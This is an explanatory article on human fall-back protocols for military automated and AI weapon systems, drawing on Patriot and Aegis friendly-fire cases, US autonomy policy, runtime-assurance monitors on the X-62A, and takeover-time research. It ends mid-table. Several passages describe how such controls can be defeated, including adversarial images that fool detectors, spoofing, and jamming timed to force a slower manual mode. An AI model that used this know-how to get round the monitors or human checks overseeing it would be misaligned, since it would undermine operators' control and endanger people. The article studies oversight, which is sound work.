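# Human fall-back protocols for military AI systems and their role in preserving accountability

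## What is a human fall-back for a military AI system?

A human fall-back protocol is a plan for handing decisions from a military weapon, vehicle or targeting tool to a named person, or for stopping the system safely if nobody can take over. The system may run on artificial intelligence or older automation. Armed forces need such plans because automated systems fail in ways that are hard to foresee. Sensors degrade, an enemy jams or deceives them, and situations arise that the software's designers did not anticipate. The problem is older than modern machine learning, and much of the experience with it comes from air-defence systems that date from the 1980s.

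Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and ballistic missiles, and its computers classify each object that the radar picks up. A battery's crew might learn that these classifications are unreliable and that it must now identify aircraft itself. The equipment allows this, as the manual from the U.S. Army (2016) lists an automatic and a manual identification mode, separate from the automatic and semi-automatic modes that govern firing. According to a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), the tactical control officer handles identification and the decision to engage, while an assistant fires the missile. That officer would now have to judge whether a dot on the screen is a friendly jet or an incoming missile, perhaps with very little time.

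During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado jet that the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, recounts what followed in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Units kept the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look before each shot. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only that the units should prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile but did find a US Navy F/A-18,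 which the missile shot down. The two shootdowns killed three aircrew.

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a jet from its own strike group in the Red Sea. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship's Identification Friend or Foe equipment, which automatically identifies friendly aircraft, had been failing for weeks and that the strike group had done little about it. A new shift took over the ship's combat information centre as the carrier's jets were returning, and the new operators did not know about the fault, according to The Washington Times (2025). The jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts. Houthi forces had fired drones and cruise missiles at the group that day, as TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes, and the team mistook the jets for more incoming weapons. Both crew members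 of the downed jet ejected and survived. The team also fired at a second jet, but the missile deactivated before impact. Navy investigators found "multiple data points" that should have marked the aircraft as friendly. The Navy then spent $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the ship's combat system, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

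Shootdowns of friendly aircraft have continued. Kuwaiti air defences destroyed three American F-15Es in March 2026, and in early December an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). The military attributed the F-16 shootdown to "incorrect targeting", which leaves open whether a person or a machine made the identification.

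### Fall-back modes, overrides, aborts and safe states

A fall-back mode is a predefined state with less automation than normal operation, in which a named person makes the decisions the machine was making. People often confuse it with other ways of restraining a machine. The Patriot air-defense system has all of them, which makes the differences easy to see.

| Term | What happens | On a Patriot battery | Who decides on the next target |
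|---|---|---|---|
| Override | A person cancels or changes one machine action | The crew halts a single engagement in automatic mode | The machine |
| Abort | A person or the system stops an action already under way | The crew aborts a missile in flight | Whoever decided before; the mode is the same |
| Safe state | The system stops, because no person can take over | Launchers go to standby and cannot fire | Nobody |
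| Fall-back mode | Decisions pass to a person until someone restores the automation | The crew switches from automatic to semi-automatic | The person |

On these definitions, the standby arrangement of 2003 looks like a safe state that commanders were using as a fall-back mode. It stopped the weapon from firing, but once the launchers returned to ready, the computer still made the decision to fire. The Army added a feature called Weapon Safe only after this improvised arrangement had failed. Weapon Safe requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement, so it is a fall-back mode in the full sense. *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), an earlier article by the same psychologist, presents it as the proper remedy.

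### Autonomy and the human "loop"

Much of the vocabulary for autonomous weapons comes from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets selected by an operator. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but "any tank of this model" does not. An operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon designed so that a person can intervene and end engagements before unacceptable damage occurs.

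These labels describe how a system is operated as much as the hardware itself. In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery fires only if a person authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. Changing the mode therefore moves the same battery from one category to another, and a fall-back mode depends on being able to make that change.

Decision-support systems are software that recommends targets or actions, which a person then approves or rejects. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two former Pentagon officials, argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published in October 2026, that such software is not a weapon system. It is used at an earlier stage, when commanders choose what to strike, and the weapon that eventually strikes may have a lot of autonomy or almost none. They also argue that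 autonomy is a matter of degree, and note that diplomats in Geneva, after a decade of talks, have only recently agreed on how to characterise lethal autonomous weapons and have yet to define them.

Writers also describe the human's role by its position relative to a control "loop". In Hawley's usage, a human in the loop keeps selected key functions and makes all or most of the decisions. A human on the loop sets goals, monitors the machine as it runs the operation, and steps in when necessary. A fall-back usually moves someone from being on the loop to being in it, often at a very difficult moment.

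US policy does not require a human in the loop for every use of force, although this is a common belief that senior defence officials have at times repeated. Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, notes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the phrase "human in the loop" appears nowhere in the directive and that its drafters left it out on purpose. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander can exercise that judgment well before a weapon finds its target. Horowitz gives the example of a future air-to-air missile with an AI-enabled seeker, fired where communications do not work. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile, but nobody can overrule it after launch. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the United States committed in its 2022 Nuclear Posture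 Review to keeping a human in the loop for actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use.

Horowitz would drop the "loop" language, because it implies continuous supervision that even ordinary guided weapons do not have. That seems right as a reading of the policy. If human judgment can be complete at the moment of launch, a weapon can satisfy the policy without any fall-back mode in which a person takes over afterwards. But the directive does include a narrower safeguard, which requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its commander's intended limits to end it or obtain further operator input.

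Some systems are under human control by default. According to Horowitz, the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected Navy ships since 1980, normally operates this way. The operator switches on the automatic mode when threats arrive faster than a person can track them. Falling back therefore returns Phalanx crews to their everyday way of working, which they presumably know well. A Patriot crew that has spent years in automatic mode is less prepared to take manual control.

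### Where the idea comes from

"Human fall-back protocol" is not a fixed term in law or engineering. The glossary of Directive 3000.09 has no entry for fall-back, but it does have entries for "operating state" and "state transition matrix", which describes how a system can move between operating states. Those two terms would be enough to specify a fall-back. The idea draws on older practice in several fields.

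In fail-safe engineering, a machine that loses power or control goes into its least dangerous condition. The railway air brake is the standard example. Air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst hose stops the train even if nobody notices the fault. Likewise, a weapon's safe state is the least dangerous condition it can enter when it loses power or control.

Manual reversion is a fall-back used in aviation. Some aircraft with hydraulically powered controls, such as the A-10 attack jet, keep a mechanical connection between the stick and the control surfaces. If the hydraulics fail, the pilot can still fly, though with much more effort and less precision. Unlike the air brake, manual reversion works only with a capable person at the controls.

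The most careful definition of "fallback" is in J3016, a driving-automation standard from the engineering society SAE International. The definition covers the response when an automated driving system fails or leaves the conditions it was designed for. Either a person resumes driving, or the person or the system brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Who must respond depends on the level of automation. At Level 3, the system issues a "request to intervene" to a "fallback-ready user", who must be fit to respond. At Level 4, the system must reach the minimal risk condition without human help.

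That division also works for weapons, where either a person takes over or the system enters a safe state. The idea of minimal risk applies less well. A car on the hard shoulder is usually safer than one with a failed driving system, but an air-defence battery that holds fire protects friendly aircraft while exposing everyone beneath an incoming missile. The Pentagon's definition of failure allows for this, since minimising the consequences of failure does not mean "never engaging targets". No single state is safe for a weapon in all circumstances, so somebody has to decide beforehand which danger matters more.

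### The five parts of a complete protocol

No standard sets out what a human fall-back must contain. The shootdowns above suggest that it needs five parts: a trigger, a defined mode, a named person, the means and skill to act, and a record. In each case, at least one of these was missing.

The trigger is the event or order that starts the change, such as a sensor fault, jamming, a lost data link or a commander's suspicion. The Pentagon counts a "perceived" loss of function as a failure, along with an actual one. A fault is a trigger only if it starts the change. Gettysburg's identification equipment had been malfunctioning for weeks, but this never led to an instruction to the people on watch.

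When the mode is defined, the crew can know which functions the machine still performs. The tactical director in 2003 either did not know or did not remember that "ready" meant "fire". The error was easy to make because Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement. Its control logic came from Safeguard, an anti-missile system built to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where the chance of hitting a friendly aircraft hardly mattered.

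The named person needs both the task and the authority to carry it out. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to engage, even in self-defence, and required its own controllers to authorise each shot. This made it clear who decided, but authorisation was often too slow for a ballistic missile. Hawley judged that the change effectively took Patriot out of combat, though fortunately no more ballistic missiles came.

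An officer with the authority to take over from an automated system also needs the means and skill to do so. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), a general study that is not about weapons, divides a working control loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention, any of which can fail. A Patriot officer on manual identification therefore needs data that do not come from the faulty classifier, enough time and knowledge to interpret them, and a control that works. According to an Army briefing after the 2003 war, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the officers' skills in keeping track of aircraft had atrophied because 12 years of training had focused mainly on ballistic missiles. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

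The last element is a record of which mode the system was in, what the display showed, who held control and what that person did. Investigators need this record because memory may not be enough. Hawley doubts that the crew that launched at the F/A-18 ever knew for certain that it had done so. A record is also useful before anything goes wrong. Reading a log of open faults aloud at the change of watch might have alerted Gettysburg's new operators to the fault they didn't know about.

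### Two claims about fall-backs

Supporters of human fall-backs make two claims that need testing. The first is that a fall-back protects against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, over other available evidence. Armed Forces Journal defines this bias as "unwarranted over-reliance on automation" and describes it as ceding control to the machine while people remain nominally in charge. A mode such as Weapon Safe should help because nothing fires until an operator agrees, but the operator is relying on a track that the computer has already labelled and may have no other evidence.

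The second claim is that fall-backs keep human responsibility for the use of force clear. They are meant to prevent a responsibility gap, where a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible for it. The operator may not have chosen the target, and the programmer could not have foreseen the situation. A protocol that puts a named person in charge seems to close the gap, but it is harder to say whether it does so fairly. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to terminate the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

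## Which modes can a system fall back to, and what starts the change?

A military system can usually fall back in more than one way, and the right choice depends on what has gone wrong. If a computer mislabels aircraft but the radar still works, a person can approve each target and leave the tracking and aiming to the machine. If the radar has failed, approving the machine's targets achieves little. Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) adapts a set of levels of human control from research on how people supervise machines. A fall-back plan must also include options to pass the task to another weapon or unit, or to stop, when a weapon's own crew cannot do the job.

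| Mode | What the person must now do | What the person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| The machine engages unless vetoed | Watch, and stop a wrong engagement in time | What the machine is about to fire at, and how long is left |
| A person approves each target | Check each recommendation and accept or refuse it | The evidence for the identification, preferably from a source other than the classifier |
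| A person selects and the machine aims | Find the target, choose it and order the shot | Everything else in the area, including friendly and civilian traffic |
| Full manual operation | Search, identify, aim and fire | A direct view or raw sensor data, plus the target's range and motion |
| Another weapon or unit takes the task | Pass on the target and make sure the other crew has accepted it | Who is in range, with ammunition and a working picture of the area |
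| Safe state | Notice that the weapon has stopped, and decide when to restart it | Why it stopped, and who is now unprotected |

The gun on a US destroyer has several of these modes. According to FAS's *Gunnery Officer*, a Navy course text, an operator normally controls the gun against surface targets from a console, monitoring the target's position and the computer's aiming solution before pressing the firing key. If equipment is broken or damaged, "casualty" configurations let the crew control the gun from other stations, with an optical sight if that still works. The Navy's specification for combat-system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, calls for descriptions of normal, alternate and backup configurations, and of how to match weapons to threats under casualty conditions.

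Broken equipment is easier to plan for than a classifier that has started giving wrong answers, because operators can see that a console is dead but the faulty classifier looks the same as one that works.

The names of modes can also mislead. On the Phalanx gun, "manual" means that the operator fires after the computer has identified a threat and recommended firing, so the operator approves a target rather than aiming at one. Another Navy system, the Ship Self-Defense System, similarly either displays a recommendation to engage or, in automatic mode, fires weapons, jams the incoming missile's radar or launches decoys, according to the training text *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*. Neither system gives its crew a realistic way to fight a fast missile entirely by hand. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018),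 a paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, points out that machines hit incoming projectiles far faster and more accurately than a human gunner could.

Approving each target is therefore often the most manual mode that is still useful in air defence, and even that takes time. The captain of the destroyer USS Carney told reporters that an engagement in the Red Sea took nine to 20 seconds from start to finish, according to Task & Purpose. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, calls on Congress to guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement. The proposal lets commanders waive the rule and exempts time-critical defensive systems, so it would probably not cover ships like Carney.

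### How Aegis divides the work

Aegis, the combat system on US cruisers and destroyers, can run the whole sequence from detection to firing. The crew decides how much of it is automatic by entering if-then rules, called "doctrine statements", at a console. According to *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a Naval War College paper by a Navy commander, the rules can refer to a contact's position, altitude, course, speed and identity, its reply to an electronic identification request, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or underwater. For example, a rule might specify how the system responds to any fast, low, inbound air contact that gives no friendly reply.

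Aegis can therefore apply different levels of automation to different targets at once. A crew could let the system fire by itself at contacts that behave like supersonic missiles, and require approval for everything else. A fall-back can also be partial. If the crew had also allowed automatic fire at slow aircraft and then stopped trusting their identification, it could require approval for those and keep automatic fire against missiles.

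However, the ship's real mode is the combined effect of every active rule, which can be hard to work out. Combat-system operators told Montgomery that they did not trust Aegis to run with a person only supervising. Much of this distrust came from not understanding how the doctrine statements interact, and some from knowing that weather and coastlines can make a radar show false contacts or miss real ones. Crews write the rules before a deployment, using what they know of local threats, and should revise them when the ship moves to a new region.

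The Navy deliberately gives people two ways to stop Aegis from firing. The doctrine statements can require an operator's permission to fire. There is also a physical control called the Fire Inhibit Switch, which needs a key and disables the vertical missile launchers.

A rule that requires permission is a fall-back mode, while the key creates a safe state, though Montgomery treats them as one safeguard. The safe state holds regardless of what the software computes, which is valuable when nobody trusts the software. But if an automatic rule is still active when someone turns the key back, the system could fire at the next contact that fits the rule. Patriot crews had the same problem in 2003, so an Aegis crew should check the active rules before it re-enables the launchers.

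Montgomery thinks the human break is becoming too dangerous to rely on. The paper opens with a fictional destroyer on a peacetime patrol in the South China Sea, with its launchers disabled and Aegis set to require permission. A salvo of missiles arrives at three times the speed of sound, the crew has less than five seconds to respond, and the ship is lost. The scenario is designed to make a point, but the point is fair. Pausing for permission usually protects friendly aircraft, but it could lead to the loss of the ship in a real attack.

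Aegis can also fall back to backup equipment without changing who decides. The Navy training text *Fire Control Systems* describes built-in tests that look for equipment failures, after which the system reconfigures itself to use backup components. This keeps the ship defended, but the crew still needs to be told about the switch because the backup may be less capable.

### The triggers and how each one fails

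The simplest trigger is an order. After the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003, Patriot operators were told to stay out of the fully automatic modes, according to Montgomery. Whoever gives the order can act on information that no sensor provides, such as news of an accident in another unit, but somebody must already suspect a problem.

The Pentagon's directive requires a weapon to fall back when it reaches the limit of time or area its commander authorised. To show why this matters, the United States told the UN talks that an attack on an authorised target can become unintended if the two sides agree a cease-fire before the weapon arrives. A time limit is only a rough safeguard against this. If a weapon has 30 minutes to find its target and a cease-fire begins after ten, it can still strike at minute 20 unless someone can contact it to stop the attack.

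Area limits depend on the weapon's estimate of its own position, so false satellite-navigation signals could lead it over the boundary without triggering the fall-back. Even inside the boundary, the weapon can misidentify something. CCW GGE (2019), a working paper from the same UN talks, accepts that limits on task, time and area might reduce unpredictability "to some extent", but warns that machine learning adds its own unpredictability. It calls the ability to deactivate a weapon an absolute minimum but "no panacea".

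Disagreement between sensors is a promising trigger because it does not rely on any one of them being right. If one radar shows a ballistic missile and another, covering the same patch of sky from a different place, shows nothing, a person should check before anyone fires. Montgomery quotes a reporter embedded with a Patriot battery in 2003, who described operators wondering whether the incoming missiles on their screens were real or "a figment of a computer's imagination", a question that a second radar might have settled.

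But sensors can also agree and be wrong, for instance when the same interference affects both. Missing data is ambiguous too. If an aircraft does not respond to an identification request, it may be hostile, its transponder may be broken, or the equipment sending the request may be faulty. A Pentagon review of the 2003 shootdowns listed poor performance of this identification equipment among the causes. Software that merges several sensors into one track can make matters worse if it shows the crew a single symbol and hides the conflict between sensors. The display must show the disagreement for it to trigger a fall-back.

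Low model confidence is an attractive trigger for AI systems, since most classifiers already produce a confidence score. The system could refer anything below, say, 90% to a person. The trouble lies in what the score measures. A typical classifier computes a raw score $s_i$ for each category and converts it into a probability:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The probabilities must add up to one across the classifier's categories. Suppose it has only three, "cruise missile", "drone" and "fighter", and gives an object raw scores of 5, 1 and 0. The formula turns these into a confidence of about 98% that the object is a cruise missile. A light aircraft, which fits none of the categories, could produce the same scores. The 98% reflects only how far the top category's score is ahead of the other two, so it can be high even when all three categories are wrong.

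A model's confidence cannot be the only trigger for a fall-back. ARI argues that a targeting model trained in one region will give confident wrong answers in another, and its report's summary says that nobody can rely on catching such errors consistently. ARI also argues that neither the operator nor the system can flag them in real time, which is a little too strong because some errors do come with low confidence.

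A better-targeted trigger checks whether the input resembles the training data. ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do poorly on images of Russia or Germany, where the landscape differs. A separate detector can measure how far each new image is from the training images and call in a person when the distance is too great. Somebody has to choose the threshold. If it is too strict, the detector will fire constantly in a new theatre of war, and the crew will either work manually all the time or switch the detector off. If it is too loose, the detector will miss images the model was not trained to handle. An enemy can also get around the detector. Schraagen (2024), in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, notes that small changes to an image can easily fool a neural classifier. Such an image may still look familiar to the detector.

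Jamming floods a receiver with noise, which is often obvious to a crew. Spoofing is harder to notice because it feeds the receiver a false signal that looks real, and the more convincing the signal, the less likely it is to trigger a fall-back. Defenders can check a suspect signal against a source the enemy cannot easily reach, such as an aircraft's gyroscopes and accelerometers, which estimate position without any outside signal. The Department of Defense counts jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of weapon failure, so its duty to minimise the consequences of failures covers all three.

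An enemy can also cause a fall-back deliberately if suspected jamming triggers it. If a battery always drops to a slower manual mode when jammed, an attacker has a good reason to jam it shortly before launching missiles. It is safer here to fall back only partially and keep automatic fire available against contacts that move like ballistic missiles. Drones face a similar problem when they lose the link to an operator, and there may also be nobody there to take over.

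### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance combines an automatic trigger with an automatic fall-back. A complex controller, such as a neural network, flies the aircraft. A much simpler monitor checks whether the aircraft is about to break one of a few fixed limits and, if so, changes the command or switches to a backup controller. This design is attractive because engineers can verify the monitor and the backup thoroughly, which they cannot do for a neural network. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) say in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* that traditional methods might need hundreds of billions of hours of testing to show that an autonomous controller is safe.

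The monitor has to act before the limit, while there is still room to recover. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, work out the right moment by repeatedly simulating what would happen if the backup manoeuvre began now. They reduce the answer to a single number:

$$h_I(x)=\min\Big\{h_b\big(\varphi_b(T,x)\big),\ \min_{0\le\theta\le T}h\big(\varphi_b(\theta,x)\big)\Big\}$$

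Here $x$ is the aircraft's present state, including its position and speed, and $\varphi_b(\theta,x)$ is the state it would reach after $\theta$ seconds of the backup manoeuvre. The function $h$ gives the margin to the nearest limit during the manoeuvre. The function $h_b$ is positive or zero if the aircraft is in a settled condition, such as level flight, when the manoeuvre ends at time $T$. As long as $h_I$ is not negative, the backup manoeuvre can still keep the aircraft within its limits and bring it to a settled condition.

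Suppose a jet is diving towards an altitude floor of 5,000 feet. In the simulation, a pull-up started at 7,000 feet would bottom out at 5,400 feet, leaving a margin of 400 feet, so the pilot or AI can keep control. At 6,500 feet the jet is still well above the floor, but a pull-up started there would bottom out at 4,900 feet, which is 100 feet too low. The monitor must therefore step in somewhere between 7,000 and 6,500 feet.

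Hobbs and colleagues describe several ways a safety system can intervene. A filtering system changes the command only as much as needed to keep the aircraft within limits. A switching system carries out a planned manoeuvre and then gives control back. The Air Force's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, for example, rolls the wings level, pulls up, and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. A latched system keeps a backup controller in control for longer, until the aircraft meets set conditions.

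Singletary and colleagues use a form of filtering that blends the pilot's command with the backup manoeuvre, adding more of the backup as the aircraft nears a limit. They tested it on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the Air Force uses for experiments. In 14 tests over five flights, a human pilot tried to break limits on acceleration, altitude and area, and the system kept the aircraft within them every time. These flights are good evidence that the method works on a real fighter flown by a person, but the evidence for a neural network flying the same type of aircraft comes from a simulation in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024).

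Runtime assurance can help with weapons only where someone can write the limit as a measurable margin, such as "stay inside this area" or "never fire into this air corridor". "Never fire at a friendly aircraft" does not qualify because a monitor would first have to identify which aircraft are friendly, and that identification failed in the Patriot and Gettysburg shootdowns. The method also hands control to simpler software rather than to a person, so it is closer to a safe state than to a human fall-back. It can, however, keep an aircraft out of danger while a person takes over.

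### The X-62A and the drones that follow it

In 2023, the Air Force Test Pilot School and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, also used the X-62A for the first dogfights between an AI-flown jet and a human-piloted F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, with the jets coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

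The team had reason to be careful. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that earlier AI agents had beaten human pilots in five out of five simulated dogfights, but that their developers had not yet trained them to follow safety guidelines.

The aircraft protects its crew in layers. Hobbs and colleagues explain that it limits experiments to a smaller range of flight conditions than an F-16 can handle, which leaves the pilot some room to recover. If an experiment crosses one of the aircraft's safety limits, a "safety trip" switches off the experimental controller and the jet returns to flying like an ordinary F-16. A safety pilot can also take control at any time. Kohler stresses that the pilots had an independent way to disengage the AI. This mattered because the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights,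 and those changes could have affected a disengage control inside that software.

The pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. FlightGlobal reports that they also left the controls alone in May 2024, when Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the jet. These results are encouraging evidence about the AI's flying, but they provide less evidence about the fall-back, since it was never used in a dogfight. The conditions were also close to the best case for a human fall-back, because a trained test pilot sat in the aircraft with no job except to watch and could take over a familiar jet.

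Few of these advantages carry over to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the uncrewed jets that the Air Force plans to fly alongside its fighters. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot of remotely piloted aircraft, gives the planned number as more than 1,000. It also lists what the X-62A tests left out: real sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries, and any mission other than air-to-air combat. A later research programme called AIR is meant to handle multiple aircraft and incomplete information.

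The Air Force seems to have published little about how these drones will hand decisions back to people. With nobody on board, the safety pilot's job must go to a remote operator, to the pilot of a nearby fighter, or to software that brings the drone to a safe state. A remote operator needs a working link, and a fighter pilot in combat has other tasks. Software is always on board, so these drones will probably rely more on runtime assurance than the X-62A did, at least to stay in the air and inside their permitted area. Decisions to fire would still need a person, or a rule that makes the drone hold fire.

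### A handover, step by step

Suppose a destroyer is running Aegis with automatic rules against both missiles and aircraft, and the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft starts to fail, as it did on Gettysburg. The ship's plan for this fault is to require approval for every aircraft target but keep automatic fire against contacts that move like supersonic missiles. A sound handover would start with an alarm that shows the crew what failed, when it failed and which tracks are affected, not just a "system fault" message. As soon as the alarm sounds, the system should suspend automatic fire against aircraft so that it does not shoot on bad data while the crew works out what happened.

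The system then announces the new mode. The Department of Defense requires a weapon's interface to show clearly which actions the operator needs to perform and which the system will. Here the display would show that a person must approve every aircraft target, that the system will still track and aim, and that missile defence remains automatic. It should also list any missiles already in flight and any engagements in progress, because changing the mode does not recall them.

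A named officer then accepts control. When pilots hand over control, one says "you have control", the other answers "I have control", and the first repeats "you have control". The officer who accepts needs the authority to approve a shot. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, point out that in war a team leader may die or a subordinate may be cut off from the team. The plan therefore needs to name a successor and have the system go to a safe state if nobody answers within a set time.

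After an officer accepts control, the crew should confirm the handover, because the system may not have actually given up control. The display shows the new mode and the officer's name, and a second person reads both aloud. If there is time, the officer checks that the approve and refuse controls respond. The system then automatically logs the time, the trigger and the change of mode, since the crew will be busy.

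Returning to automatic operation needs stricter rules than leaving it. The ground-collision system can safely give control back within seconds, because the pilot can see that the aircraft is no longer heading for the ground. An identification fault on the ship, however, may come and go. If the ship returned to automatic fire each time the equipment recovered, the mode could change several times in a few minutes, and the crew would lose track of whether they or the system controlled firing. The ship should therefore stay in manual mode until a person orders it back to automatic.

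Before giving that order, the commander should know that technicians have found and fixed the fault, and that the equipment has correctly identified some aircraft the crew already knows to be friendly. The crew should also review every track labeled during the fault, because a jet marked as hostile an hour ago may still carry that label. The crew then checks the active doctrine statements, repeats the announcement and confirmation, and makes a new log entry.

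The plan must allow an exception for a mass attack. If dozens of drones and missiles attack at once and the crew cannot approve targets fast enough, a commander may reasonably return to fully automatic fire before the fault is fixed and accept the danger to friendly aircraft. The plan should specify who can make that choice and require a warning to friendly pilots to stay clear.

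## Can people take over in time, and can they still do the job?

In a fall-back, an officer who was supervising a machine that seldom needed help must suddenly take control, work out what has gone wrong, decide what to do and perhaps do the machine's work by hand. Armed forces publish few measurements of how well their crews manage this, so most of the evidence comes from factories, cars, airliners and ship steering.

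### Why supervisors start behind

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in industrial plants. Engineers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, which usually includes watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But someone who runs a process by hand needs time to build a mental picture of it, which includes predictions and half-finished plans as well as readings. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over quickly from automation must act on very little information.

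People also struggle to monitor a display when little happens on it. In experiments Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people could not do so effectively for more than about half an hour. Industrial plants therefore need alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm has stopped working. Automation can also hide a growing fault by correcting for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously, which a faulty classifier does not do.

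*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) reports an experiment on how people take over when automation fails. Participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. The experiment compared five levels of automation, from lowest to highest: the person decided alone, the program recommended a choice, the program acted if the person agreed, it acted unless the person vetoed the choice, or it acted without the person. The program then failed, and participants had to make the decisions themselves.

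In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, people who had worked under full automation took longer to decide after the automation failed than people who had worked by hand. Intermediate levels of automation did less harm. Participants under full automation still knew the basic facts but understood less well what those facts meant for their task. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working through information to passively receiving it. An officer watching an automatic air-defence system could similarly be able to read out every track on the screen without seeing which one is out of place.

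One remedy is to keep the person partly involved, for example by requiring approval for each target, but the evidence for this is less clear. Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested 30 people on a fast-changing control task at various levels of automation, with occasional failures. People recovered worse from a failure if the machine had also been carrying out the actions. Yet they understood the situation better, and had less work, when the machine chose among the options. A later study, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describes research on the benefits of medium levels of automation as somewhat mixed. Which part of the job the person keeps probably matters a good deal. An officer who approves targets all day gets little practice at finding and identifying aircraft without the machine.

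### Takeover times in cars

Driving researchers have the best measurements of how long a takeover takes. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies in which a driver had to take control back from an automated car. The time ran from the warning, or from the hazard if there was no warning, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest drivers had a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry.

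Some of the findings probably apply to weapon crews. In a handful of studies, drivers responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to a sound or a vibration than to a visual warning alone. Holding a device such as a phone slowed them by about 1.3 seconds. Drivers were one second faster on their second takeover than on their first. This suggests that a weapon's alarm should be audible, that the person who must respond should have free hands, and that crews should rehearse.

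The figure of 2.72 seconds is much less useful for combat. It measures the time until the driver first acted, which does not show that the driver had understood the situation. Zhang and colleagues note that in several experiments with short warnings or high mental workload, drivers reacted quickly but hazardously, for example by braking severely. Accidents also depend on the slowest drivers, not the average ones, and the averages left out people who never responded. All but five of the studies took place in simulators, where nobody could get hurt. Earlier reviews had suggested that a fully distracted driver needed at least seven seconds, or that ten was adequate, but Zhang and colleagues declined to recommend any general figure.

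Drivers also have a default response, braking, which usually makes things safer even before they know exactly what is wrong. An air-defence officer has no such default and must first identify the object, which is likely to take much longer than braking.

The captain of USS Carney gave a figure of nine to 20 seconds for an engagement in the Red Sea, but that crew was presumably expecting attacks and already following the tracks on its screens. A crew that has been supervising an automatic system on a quiet night would have more to catch up on, so it might not be able to take over as quickly.

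### A time budget for air defence

Suppose a ship's identification equipment fails while an unknown object is 15 km away and closing at 250 metres per second, about the speed of an airliner or a slow cruise missile. Dividing the distance by the speed gives the time before it arrives:

$$t = \frac{d}{v} = \frac{15{,}000\ \text{m}}{250\ \text{m/s}} = 60\ \text{s}$$

At 600 metres per second, nearly twice the speed of sound, the same distance leaves only 25 seconds. The table compares these times with how long each step of a takeover might take. The step durations are illustrative assumptions, not measurements.

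| Step | Time needed | Time since the alarm | Distance left at 250 m/s | Distance left at 600 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the alarm | 5 s | 5 s | 13.75 km | 12 km |
| Rebuild the picture | 20 s | 25 s | 8.75 km | 0 km |
| Check the object's identity | 15 s | 40 s | 5 km | – |
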